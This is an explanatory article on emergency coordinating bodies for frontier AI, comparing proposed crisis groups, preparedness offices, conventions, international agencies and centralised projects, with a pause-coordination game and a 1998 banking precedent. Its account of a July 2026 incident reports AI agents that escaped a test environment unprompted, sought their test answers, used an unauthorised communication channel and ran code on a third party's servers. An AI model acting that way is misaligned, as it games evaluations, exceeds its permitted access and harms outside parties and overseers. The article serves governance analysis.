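# Emergency Coordinating Bodies for Frontier AI: Powers, Persuasion and Durability

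## What is an emergency coordinating body, and when would frontier AI need one?

An emergency coordinating body is a temporary organisation that governments or companies set up during a crisis, or in preparation for one, so that parties who normally decide separately can act together. Governments have created such bodies for wars, bank failures and epidemics. For frontier AI, the parties would be the companies and state projects that train the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, in 2026 these are mainly American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI), but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are catching up.

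An emergency coordinating body has three distinguishing features. First, it is temporary. Its founders expect it to close once the emergency has passed, even if they cannot say when that will be. Second, it responds to a crisis. Some event or finding, called the trigger, brings the body or its powers into operation, though its founders may design it years ahead and leave it dormant until then. Third, the parties keep making their own decisions. Each developer still owns its models, pays its staff and chooses its research, while the body works on the few choices that go badly when everyone makes them alone. A body that can order a pause restricts a developer's choices for a while but does not take over the company.

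The case for waiting until a crisis is political. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China and weak public institutions make binding coordination close to impossible in ordinary times. In a crisis, authority briefly concentrates, and officials or technical experts can get past people who would normally block them. The response stalls if others dispute that authority, and the opportunity passes as attention moves on. The paper's case studies suggest that crisis responses work best when they draw on existing institutions and monitoring, which is a problem for a body that has to be put together in a week.

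### Regulators, treaty organisations and merged projects

Most of the institutions AI executives proposed in 2026 are permanent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models, as TechCentral reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an independent Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). All of these would have steady work because new models keep arriving, whereas an emergency body may have little to do until something goes wrong.

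A treaty organisation also differs in that its members are states, bound by lasting obligations that usually take years to negotiate. In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). That work would be ongoing too, whether or not it was based on a treaty. A single merged AI project would go furthest, because it would pool the developers' staff and computers in one laboratory and leave no separate parties to coordinate.

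These lines can blur. A regulator can keep a crisis desk, and a temporary body can settle in and become permanent.

### The emergencies at issue

An AI system may do things that its developer or user never authorised, possibly to third parties. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case.

Someone may steal a model's weights, the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the US government's readiness for three scenarios, including theft by a foreign actor. They warned that such a theft could badly weaken the government's ability to respond. A thief can copy the weights, and the government cannot recall those copies by giving orders to the original developer.

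A new model may show a sudden jump in dangerous capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which in tests found critical flaws in internet infrastructure that human programmers had missed for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described widespread concern among technology, banking and government officials, and in June the White House barred Anthropic from releasing its models to non-US citizens. The jump can also come after release. In Wasil and colleagues' biological scenario, users of a public model bypass its safeguards and use it to develop weapons.

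Finally, AI research may speed up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Wasil and colleagues imagined a company whose current model makes its research two to three times faster and whose next model, by early estimates, makes it ten times faster. Evaluators cannot tell whether the new model is hiding its intentions, but the company uses it internally anyway because it fears that a less cautious rival will get ahead. They present this only as a plausible illustration, but it shows the coordination problem clearly, because everyone in it might prefer to go slower if the others did.

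In a 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said these tools do not yet exist, and they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signatories disagree about a lot. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

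These emergencies call for different kinds of help. A theft of model weights requires warning and defence, probably within hours. Self-accelerating research might unfold over months, and the proposed remedy is for several developers to slow down together. A body designed for one of these emergencies could be nearly useless in the other.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents, software that pursues a task over many steps without supervision, were built on OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately off and in an environment that should have kept them from the open internet. Without any human directing them to, the agents got out and looked for the answers to their test. They were able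 to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI learned of all this piece by piece. In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but cybersecurity testing resumed. The company admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the incident did not understand what the agents' communications meant.

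The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, reported it to law enforcement, and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 19 July prompted its own investigation, which linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part the next day.

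Reuters' sources gave a somewhat different account. Two said OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, and four said the companies first spoke on 20 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeated the report and added that OpenAI had complained of inaccuracies without specifying them. The two versions may be compatible, but the order of events was still unclear to Congress in August, when Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked in a letter whether OpenAI had identified the breach before or after Hugging Face did.

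The new AI laws arguably did not require anyone to be told. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical terms. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth requires that the model used deception against its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the first two conditions arguable and the last very hard to meet. They object that nobody can judge such conditions without the information that a report is supposed to supply. They would make weight theft and loss of control reportable even where no harm has followed.

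California's emergency office reached the same practical result. Its deputy director for homeland security told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. Developers must report incidents that do meet it within 15 days. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee had to write to OpenAI on 3 August to request one. The White House was drafting a framework for frontier models that summer, and the version it showed companies in early August had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

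An emergency body would probably have helped between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. Its chief executive later said that the company had suspected a frontier developer, but it had no common channel for asking all of them at once. A warning might also have prompted other developers to check their own records sooner, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. It is less clear that a body would have helped with the signals missed in May and June, because only one company had them and its staff had not recognised them as something to warn others about.

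People also disagree about whether the breach was the relevant kind of emergency. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Whoever writes the trigger for an emergency body has to decide in advance which of these interpretations would activate the body.

### Tasks and the powers they need

The tasks that such a body might take on range from passing along a message to stopping a company's main line of work.

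| Task | What it asks of developers | What the body needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | Report incidents and near misses early | Trust and confidentiality, or a legal duty to report |
| Establish the facts | Open logs and staff to outsiders | Consent, or power to demand documents and testimony |
| Follow a common plan | Agree on thresholds, containment rules and drills | Technical standing and the ability to convene |
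| Slow down or pause together | Give up time that a rival could use | Agreement, and a way to check that others comply |
| Order a pause | Stop work whether or not they agree | Legal power to issue orders and penalise disobedience |

Persuasive authority is the ability to change what others do through information, convening, reputation or appeal, without legal power to compel them. It can work well for warnings, which do the sender little harm if the recipients keep them confidential. It is weaker when the facts embarrass someone. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, and they learned a great deal. But the inquiry covered only 18 days, and the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had handled the incident, according to Mission Local.

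Enforceable authority is a legal power to issue orders and penalise those who disobey. Alabama's attorney general used a power of this sort in August to subpoena OpenAI. A pause needs such authority most, because a developer loses by complying and may gain by refusing. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Developers could in principle solve this by agreement, without any law, if each could see that the others had stopped too.

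However, an emergency coordinating body needs information as well as legal power. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A body that can halt a training run still has to learn that the run is dangerous, and the people who know may be less forthcoming with an official who can shut them down.

One answer to this is backstop power, an enforceable power that the body or its sponsor keeps in reserve while the body persuades. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would rather the laboratories design mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily before the US government steps in. Companies tend to reason this way when they believe an order may come. When they don't, no threat of enforcement backs their promises. On 9 November 2026, after a remote meeting of governments and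 companies, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a text that commits developers to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

### Three questions about durability

Whether an emergency body would last can mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

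One question is whether the body survives, meaning that it continues both to exist and to do its work. An organisation that keeps its name and budget has not survived in this sense if developers no longer answer its calls.

Another question is whether the work continues elsewhere after the body closes, which is a transfer of functions. Suppose a body collects incident reports for two years, then hands its registry and staff to a permanent regulator. The body would no longer count as a surviving organisation, but developers would still file the same reports.

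The last is whether the body ends when it should. Founders can write a sunset clause, which closes the body or cancels a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Financial Stability Board, an international body that came out of the 2007–08 financial crisis, as an example of durable governance. Permanence may do little harm in a forum that shares information. It is more worrying in a body that can halt a company's research, because someone would keep an exceptional power after the reason for it had gone. The right end date is also harder to set for some emergencies than for others. Engineers can tell when they have closed a breach, but nobody can say in advance when self-accelerating research will stop being dangerous.

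## What kinds of body have been proposed?

Proposals for handling an AI emergency take five main forms. The smallest is a crisis group around a head of government. A government could also keep an emergency unit in its administration. States could hold an emergency convention or found an international agency able to halt development. The most drastic proposal is for one centralised project to absorb the developers.

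### A crisis group around the president

The 2026 essay *The Scramble* imagines a US president who becomes alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all of humanity combined, and calls the heads of the AI companies and his top security advisers to the White House. They have two to four weeks to settle a national strategy and reach a first deal. That interim deal, which would include China, gives negotiators about three months to prepare a durable agreement, with other countries and probably Congress involved. The essay puts a makeshift deal first because treaties are slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

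The American companies would sign a Pacing Charter that sets out what they will not do and how they will check on one another. Signing would be voluntary, but the government would have incentives and penalties to encourage it. The companies could keep developing AI for now but would promise to stop short of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors faster than people can understand or control. To verify this, the government would use methods it already trusts, such as spies, satellites and inspections of the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous training runs. One reader of the essay suggested a simpler check, since an inspector can see with the naked eye whether a data centre has the networking hardware that a large training run needs, but admitted that a country could still use its chips for research on better algorithms.

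The model for this kind of body is the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, which advised President John F. Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day he met with about fifteen advisers to discuss whether to bomb the island, invade it, or blockade it while negotiating. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

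ExComm is a less reassuring precedent than it used to be. Early accounts, many of them by Kennedy's own circle, described brilliant crisis management. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, historians now tend to see a dangerous draw that owed much to last-minute compromise and luck. Participants did not reveal until decades later that there had been Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. After the thirteen days, the two sides still faced difficult negotiations over how to carry out what their leaders had promised in general terms.

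Kennedy also commanded the ships and aircraft his advisers were discussing, but a president in the scramble would deal with companies that own the models and could refuse to sign. The LessWrong contributor mikko adds that verifiably stopping AI development is much harder than removing missiles from Cuba.

Some readers also objected to the timing. One argued that pausing now would be simpler and more robust than promising to pause later at just the right moment, and that a pause becomes more fragile as developers get closer to dangerous capabilities. The essay answers that nobody has the political will to pause now, and that experience with frontier models so far has been useful and may help researchers align later ones.

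The objectors can cite Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that researchers cannot reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Once a developer has trained a dangerous system, a government has to control how people use it as well as what developers train next, which is more invasive than controlling training alone.

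The objectors seem right about the mechanics. A pause planned for later needs someone to recognise when to start it, and OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. But an early pause is simpler only if somebody is willing to order it. The scramble has a similar problem, because only the president can call the meeting and nothing happens until the president is alarmed.

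The author therefore places much hope in preparation. By the essay's estimate, fewer than 100 people work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and many of them are designing elaborate systems that no government would trust in the first weeks of a crisis. The author would rather they wrote the memo for the emergency meeting and worked out what inspectors could do with existing tools.

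### An emergency unit inside a government

Wasil and colleagues propose an AI emergency preparedness office in the US government, so that officials are working on the problem before the president asks. They suggest modelling it on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which was set up after the Covid-19 pandemic. Its staff would include AI specialists and people from defence, risk management and emergency planning. They would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in regular contact with developers, coordinate other agencies and alert the president when something was wrong.

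Other recommendations in the same paper would keep the office informed. Officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. A hotline would have staff who can recognise an AI emergency when a caller describes one. The government would also station auditors inside the companies, as American nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants.

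The office could write a plan for each type of emergency, listing the red lines that would activate it and contacts at the developers and the firms that supply their computing power. Regular drills would test the plans.

However, the office would depend heavily on others. If AI research accelerates out of control, Wasil and colleagues want the federal government to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts together within 48 hours. They do not list a power to halt anything among the office's responsibilities. They also do not settle what legal or technical means the government would need, such as a way to shut down a data centre quickly, though they think having those means before the emergency may be essential.

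The weak point is therefore the handover from the office to people with power. Wasil and colleagues worry that a senior official who hears that AI systems are speeding up AI research may not understand why this threatens security, and may dismiss it. An office that has spent years briefing those officials would have a better chance of convincing them than a stranger would.

This is probably the easiest proposal to adopt, because officials can prepare for each threat without first agreeing on how likely it is. The authors also argue that preparing need not affect innovation. In July 2026, an office like this could at least have given Hugging Face one number to call.

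### An emergency convention of states

The research organisation Forethought has published a rough sketch of an international convention to govern what it calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI makes technological development much faster. The parties would define in advance the threshold at which this period begins. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed that threshold, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines.

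The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month from that point and to host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and did nothing aggressive in the meantime, such as stealing model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on a very long list of subjects, including limits on AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights (if any) of digital beings, and ways of protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

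The threshold has to come before one country is powerful enough to ignore everyone else, but late enough for politicians to see that an explosion may be near. Forethought thinks an agreed starting point would make it easier for politicians to act, because it turns a gradual process into a single event. But a reader of the sketch worried that the panel might declare an explosion because models had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader also worried that governments might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up slowly.

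A month is very little time for this agenda. Forethought expects negotiators to do much of the drafting in advance, as often happens with a new country's constitution. It also expects AI systems to help the delegates deliberate, and says the convention could run longer if necessary. Those answers are reasonable for subjects that negotiators can foresee, but the convention is also meant to deal with issues that nobody has thought of yet, and delegates would still have to bargain over the drafts. Scher and colleagues think leaders would probably want years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. A month might be enough to agree on a longer pause and a timetable for everything else, which would make the convention rather like the interim deal in the scramble.

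The American lead limits how much longer the pause could last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *The Scramble* offers a guess of 10 to 14 months, partly because Chinese developers could no longer learn from new American advances. On either estimate, the United States would still be ahead after a month's pause. Forethought admits that a month might be too long if the lead were only a few months, and that the plan does not help if the explosion takes days or weeks. An agreement that started the pause automatically when the panel made its decision would at least save the time it takes delegates to arrive.

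Rivals are less certain to come. A country that pauses could contribute to the treaties, but Forethought expects that the United States would still make the final decisions, much as Americans wrote almost all of the United Nations Charter. Staying away would also give a country an extra month to catch up or steal model weights, though Forethought thinks the benefits of taking part would be greater.

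That seems optimistic for China, which would give up development time in return for a chance to offer advice that Washington could ignore. The United States might also soon be too powerful for any treaty to restrain. One remedy in the sketch is an agreement that further development must go through an international collaboration. Giving other countries more power at the convention would also make joining more attractive, but Forethought considers that much less feasible politically. The admission rule would also work only if someone could verify the pauses quickly.

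The United States also has reasons to refuse, since the leader in a race may expect to win everything by continuing. Forethought mainly replies that a pause would reduce the risk of theft, interruptions to the chip supply and pre-emptive attacks by other countries. It also suggests that AI researchers could form a union whose members would stop work after the threshold if the government broke its promise.

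### An international agency able to halt development

A convention can stop development only if the states that attend it carry out the decision. Some authors want a permanent international organisation that could stop development itself. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) urged governments to create the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board. Scientists from all the member states would work on AGI in a single secure institution, and nobody else would be allowed to.

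A limit on computing power would bar anyone outside MAGIC from training a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), which the authors describe as around the size of ChatGPT. MAGIC, or a regulator it certifies, would oversee training runs below this limit but above a lower danger threshold.

MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for detecting danger, alerting officials and triggering a "kill switch", which would stop AI development or withdraw a model already in use. The switch would depend partly on regulators reaching developers and computing providers quickly. In regular drills, regulators would measure how long it takes to halt a training run.

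Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement under which the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, would be the first members of an Executive Council. The council would govern a coalition open to other countries. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict even by the standards of existing models, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

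To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If a country openly defied the ban, members could apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting its project.

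The agreement would also prohibit some research, though the authors admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They argue that the limits on computing would otherwise soon be useless, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without asking permission.

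The agreement would begin when enough leaders feared superintelligence, and no particular incident would trigger it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough. They propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

MAGIC and the MIRI agreement would both have powers better suited to the danger than those of a voluntary charter. But both depend on rival states accepting foreign control over a technology that each sees as a source of power, and inspections could also expose secrets. Such an organisation would be of little use in the first week of a crisis unless states had built it beforehand.

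### One centralised project

MAGIC comes close to the fifth form, because it would be the world's only AGI project. A government could also centralise development nationally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project safer in the United States, without taking a position on whether the country should pursue one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power. That could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project without formally nationalising the companies, though experts dispute whether it would work in practice.

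Her rules for stopping are the most detailed in any of these proposals. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run halted by going to one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and extending it would require approval from increasingly senior people. If the project did not resolve the concern at a lower level, its board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt.

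Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse the rule, which is one reason for requiring senior approval after the first hour.

The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints, including before and after the main training phase and before staff use a new model internally. At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue, and could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Congress would create the board by law and give it binding authority. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee of 1945, which a panel of four physicists could advise but not bind.

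Researchers cannot yet make full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. The project might not accept them. It would end the race between American companies, but the government would most likely have founded it to reach AGI before its adversaries, and its leaders would know that. The board can resist the pressure to keep going only if its members are willing to delay a national priority on evidence that experts dispute.

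A merged project has no separate companies to coordinate, so it is hardly an emergency coordinating body, but companies could adopt its stopping rules without merging. Under a rule like Toyota's, one worried employee at OpenAI could have paused the evaluation in June for an hour while others took another look.

### Temporary bodies and permanent ones

Only the crisis group and the convention are truly temporary. The group would finish its main work within weeks, and the convention would last a month unless the delegates extended it. Both are meant to have lasting results, with the scramble leading to a stable international deal and the convention to a set of treaties. *The Scramble* leaves open who would decide that pacing should end, and warns that people who benefit from resuming, or from never resuming, could capture the decision.

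The preparedness office would be permanent and wait for emergencies. MAGIC would also be permanent, with its emergency system as one function among several. MIRI intends its agreement to end once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggests conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research. But it expects that this could take decades, and governments would have to agree that the danger had passed. A centralised project has no natural end date either. Hastings-Woodhouse asks its leaders to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI, and to remain willing to give up the goal of building it.

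| Form | Members | Trigger | Powers | Intended lifespan | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis group (the scramble) | President, security advisers, heads of AI companies | The president becomes alarmed | Executive action and a voluntary charter | 2–4 weeks, then an interim deal of about 3 months | The president acts in time |
| Emergency unit (preparedness office) | Officials with AI, security and emergency expertise | Red lines written into plans | Forecasts, plans and warnings; no listed power to halt | Permanent | Senior officials understand the warning and can act on it |
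| Emergency convention | The United States and states that verifiably pause | An expert panel declares that the world has crossed the threshold | Drafts treaties during a US pause | One month, extendable | Rivals pause in return for limited influence |
| International agency (MAGIC, MIRI agreement) | Member states; under the MIRI agreement, led by the United States and China | MAGIC's switch: risk above an agreed level. MIRI agreement: enough political will | Limits on training, inspections, power to halt | MAGIC: permanent. MIRI agreement: until the danger passes, possibly decades | Rival powers accept shared control and inspection |
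| Centralised project | Government, with the developers' staff and computers | A government decision to centralise | Direct control of training; staff, board and president can stop it | No fixed end | A project founded to win a race agrees to pause |

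## How can a body without legal powers get companies to act together?

A crisis group might get AI companies to sign a voluntary charter within weeks, but it could not punish one that signed and then carried on as before, so it would have to rely on persuasion. It could pool information, give every company the same plan and assure each developer that the others will comply. It could also put companies' reputations at stake, use government contracts as an inducement, and hint that compulsion may come later.

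### Pooling information

The least demanding thing such a body can ask of developers is to share information. Each company knows about its own incidents and hears rumours about other companies' incidents, so a body that collects reports from all of them can notice when two companies each know about a different part of the same problem, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026.

A warning can prompt other developers to check their own systems without being asked. However, a developer that learns a rival is about to train a much stronger model may hurry. So a body would probably do better to share news of failures widely and restrict news of capabilities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests tiered access to sensitive material or delayed release.

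### A common plan

Developers who all want to cooperate still have to agree on what to do. After a serious incident, one might stop training, another might only postpone its next release, and a third might cut its agents off from the internet, each believing it had done its part.

The leading developers already have safety policies that set the capability levels at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that these policies leave a "coordination gap". Each company defines its own thresholds and plans its own response, usually for one type of hazard at a time. Some emergencies would fit none of these types. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is.

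The companies also know too little about each other. If one announces that its new model has passed a threshold, its rivals can look up the threshold, but they cannot tell how its leaders will weigh the evidence, how long they will wait, or what they expect other companies to do. Mengesha warns that in a crisis the companies would either be discussing these things for the first time or acting without knowing how the others reason.

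Companies have reasons to leave the coordination gap open. A developer that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also preserve its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Mengesha finds one case in which a developer's conduct depends on what others do, but there the effect is to allow weaker safeguards. Anthropic has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

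Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and might discover that three developers were each waiting for one of the others to confirm an incident before acting.

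A basic registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, regular drills and a body to review the plans. Nobody would have to agree on how likely a disaster is. But Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that a registry could make everyone overconfident. Drills would expose some plans that companies cannot carry out, but they would reveal little about companies' intentions, because a developer gives up nothing by pausing in a drill.

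### Assurance: an example with two developers

A developer may know what the plan requires and still hesitate because it doubts that the others will comply. An example shows when reassurance can solve this problem. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or to race. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's result first.

| | B pauses | B races |
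|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 or 5 |
| A races | 3 or 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers prefer pausing together (a payoff of 4 each) to racing together (2 each). Pausing alone is the worst outcome, with a payoff of 0. The most important payoff is the one a developer gets by racing while the other pauses.

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3. If A expects B to pause, A does best by pausing too, which is worth 4 rather than 3. If A expects B to race, A does best by racing too, which is worth 2 rather than 0. Both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Two developers can end up in a race that neither wants simply because each expects the other to race.

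If A thinks that B will pause with probability q, pausing gives A an average payoff of 4q, while racing gives 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is better only when q is above two-thirds, so a developer that is 60% sure its rival will pause would still race. A coordinating body can help without penalties by raising that confidence, for example by having both companies announce the pause together or by letting inspectors confirm that each has stopped.

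Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 5. Assurance no longer works, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause gains 1 by racing. The body therefore needs a penalty for racing. A joint pause holds only if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, exceeds 1, so that racing alone yields less than the 4 from pausing together. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to be more than 4.

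That protects an existing pause, but it may not end a race. When both developers are racing, each gets 2 minus the expected penalty, and would get 0 by pausing alone. Racing therefore stops being stable only when the expected penalty exceeds 2, which would require a fine of more than 8 with the same inspectors. For expected penalties between 1 and 2, both pausing and racing are stable, so assurance matters again. At 1.5, each developer needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will pause before it is better off pausing too.

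### Reputation, contracts and the hint of compulsion

A body that cannot fine companies needs other ways to deter them from breaking promises. One is public reputation. A developer that publicly promises to pause and then secretly trains a model may lose customers, and employees who care about safety may leave. The White House accord of September 2026, which has no legal force, relies largely on reputation. But reputation is a deterrent only when people can find out about a breach and agree that it was one. It can also discourage a pause, since investors may think better of a company that doesn't stop.

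Government contracts give a sponsor something more concrete to offer or withhold. Mengesha proposes that good response plans could help a company qualify for public procurement, government computing power or lighter regulation. Companies could also post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. In the example, a contract worth 1.5 would sustain a pause if a company that cheated were certain to lose it, but not if the chance of losing it were one in two. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere might care little about government contracts.

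The body or its sponsor can hint at compulsion, so that companies accept a mild arrangement now to avoid a harsher one later. Bernard Baruch, who led American industrial mobilisation in the First World War, had government powers behind him when he bargained with industry.

The example is much simplified. With five or ten developers, one holdout could spoil a pause that all the rest wanted, and that company might be in a country whose government had no interest in stopping it. Developers also have different incentives, since a company that is behind may see a pause by the leader as its only chance to catch up, while a leader may fear losing its position for good.

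It also treats the decision as a single event. In practice, developers could pause for a month, check on each other, and renew the pause. If they expect to face the same choice many times, the threat of returning to a race can sustain a pause without any fine, even when racing alone yields 5. A developer that cheats then gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so the threat is enough to deter a developer that values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat fails if one round of racing could win the whole contest, which is what many people fear about self-accelerating AI research.

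Real payoffs are also less certain than those in a payoff table. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players could avert a disaster by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome and understood what was at stake. AI developers disagree about where the danger begins and how bad it would be.

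### The creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Banks have had to solve similar problems quickly. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, had about $30 of debt for every $1 of capital at the end of 1997. In August 1998, after Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying its debts, the fund lost 44% of its value. If all the firms dealing with LTCM had tried to close their positions with it at once, they could have set off a fire sale and damaged the wider economy. Fleming and Liu describe in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York got these firms to rescue the fund instead, without lending any public money.

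LTCM contacted William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, on 18 September, and his staff visited the fund two days later. The New York Fed had been following LTCM through its ordinary monitoring, but it understood how dangerous the fund's positions were only after this visit. On 22 September it invited three large firms to discuss the problem and soon added a fourth. That evening it put the idea of a joint rescue to a group of thirteen, but they could not agree on how much each should pay.

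The talks resumed the next morning but stopped when a group led by the investor Warren Buffett offered to buy the fund. That offer lapsed at 12:30. With no other solution available, the firms reached an agreement at about 6 p.m. Fourteen of them paid $3.625 billion, an average of about $259 million each, for 90% of LTCM. A committee of the new owners supervised the fund's managers, who sold most of the remaining positions and returned the money by the end of 1999.

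Two firms in the talks refused to pay. The better-known one was Bear Stearns, which is absent from the list of fourteen contributors in BloombergQuint's *Yes Bank Rescue*. Both firms benefited from calmer markets without putting up any money, which gave firms a real incentive to let others pay. The rescue still went ahead because the other fourteen firms could raise the sum it needed. An AI pause may be less able to withstand a refusal. If one leading developer refuses, the others cannot compensate by pausing more, and their restraint may even increase what it gains by continuing.

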